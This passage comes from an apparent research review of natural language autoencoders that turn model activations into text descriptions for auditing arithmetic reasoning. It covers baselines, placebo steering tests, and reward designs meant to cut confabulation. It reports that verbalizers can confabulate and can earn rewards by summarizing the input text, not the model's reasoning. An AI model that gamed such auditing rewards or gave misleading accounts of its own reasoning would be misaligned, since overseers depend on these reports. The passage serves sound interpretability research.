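The first baseline was the average activation over the problems. For Qwen, this average was closer to the true activations than the reconstructions were, so variance explained was negative on this set. Much of the error was a constant offset. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions on the easiest problems were closer to the true activations than the average was.

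They then varied only the price of a can of soup in a question about how many cans a dollar would buy. The average over these variants beat the reconstructions for all three models. Qwen's reconstructions hardly changed with the price, while Gemma's clearly did. So an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in general text and still miss the differences that matter in a calculation.

The second baseline tested descriptions written from the problem statement alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten of these imitations for each problem without seeing the activation. The best of the ten allowed the activation to be reconstructed as well as the real description did, although a single imitation was usually worse. Choosing the best requires the true activation, which helps the baseline somewhat, but a choice among ten conveys at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. The reconstruction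 score therefore gives little reason to think the real descriptions contain steps that the imitations lack.

On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each answered 45 correctly. The table shows the share of descriptions that met each standard.

| Description | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
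| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7, the answer 2 and some irrelevant numbers. Most descriptions were far less coherent, and Qwen's were nearly useless.

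The contrast between correct and wrong answers matters most to an auditor. If a verbalizer read the model's actual steps, it should sometimes report faulty ones when the answer is wrong. Here, the verbalizers produced sensible steps mainly when the answer was right, as we would expect if they recovered the problem and solved it from their own knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the models had guessed on the problems they got wrong, since there would be no steps to report. The verbalizers also read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the answer may not yet have been determined.

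Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers came with a description that convincingly explained the error. In one, the model had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description referred to pseudoprimes, which are composite numbers that pass certain tests for primes. 561 is the smallest pseudoprime of one kind. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it answered 6.

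A placebo test makes this success much less impressive. On 65 problems chosen as good candidates for the technique, steering with the edited description corrected 11 answers, and steering with the vector from another problem, picked at random, corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have worked about as well. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the pseudoprime mistake without the description. The placebo result casts less doubt on Anthropic's "mouse" experiment, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that particular rhyme.

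Hu and Greenblatt also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. When the oracle had access to activations from the problem text, it wrote fluent solutions with correct answers, apparently just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. At least in those cases, the oracle was solving the problem itself.

### Longer training and rewards for true claims

Hu and Greenblatt suggested that better reconstruction might bring out more detailed reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with a simpler version of the mathematics task. A description passed if it mentioned a plausible technique for the problem and answer. Scores rose during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. The reward may favor details that help rebuild the activation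 over details that help an auditor.

Other abilities, including the recovery of secret words, kept improving for most of training, but the score for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed roughly flat after the first 100 iterations. That task depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and the model's activations may contain little information about this.

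Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B identified a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. Qwen's activations may thus hold information that does not appear in its answers. Part of the gain could also come from the verbalizer's training, so a copy of Qwen fine-tuned to describe texts in the same way would be a fairer baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would not have needed the activations.

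Findings differ on whether longer training makes descriptions less truthful. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased, and that an index combining the two correlated with the variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this does not prove that better reconstruction causes the errors. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor removes noise from an activation using the description, which can reward details that leave the average unchanged. Flow-NLA limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in useful information.

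A more direct approach is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward for the last 50 iterations and substantially improved accuracy, but when they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports fewer false names in descriptions from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no loss of the information needed for reconstruction. Both rewards are based on checking claims against the input text. A verbalizer could earn the full reward by summarizing that text accurately, even if its claims about the model's reasoning were no more reliable than before.
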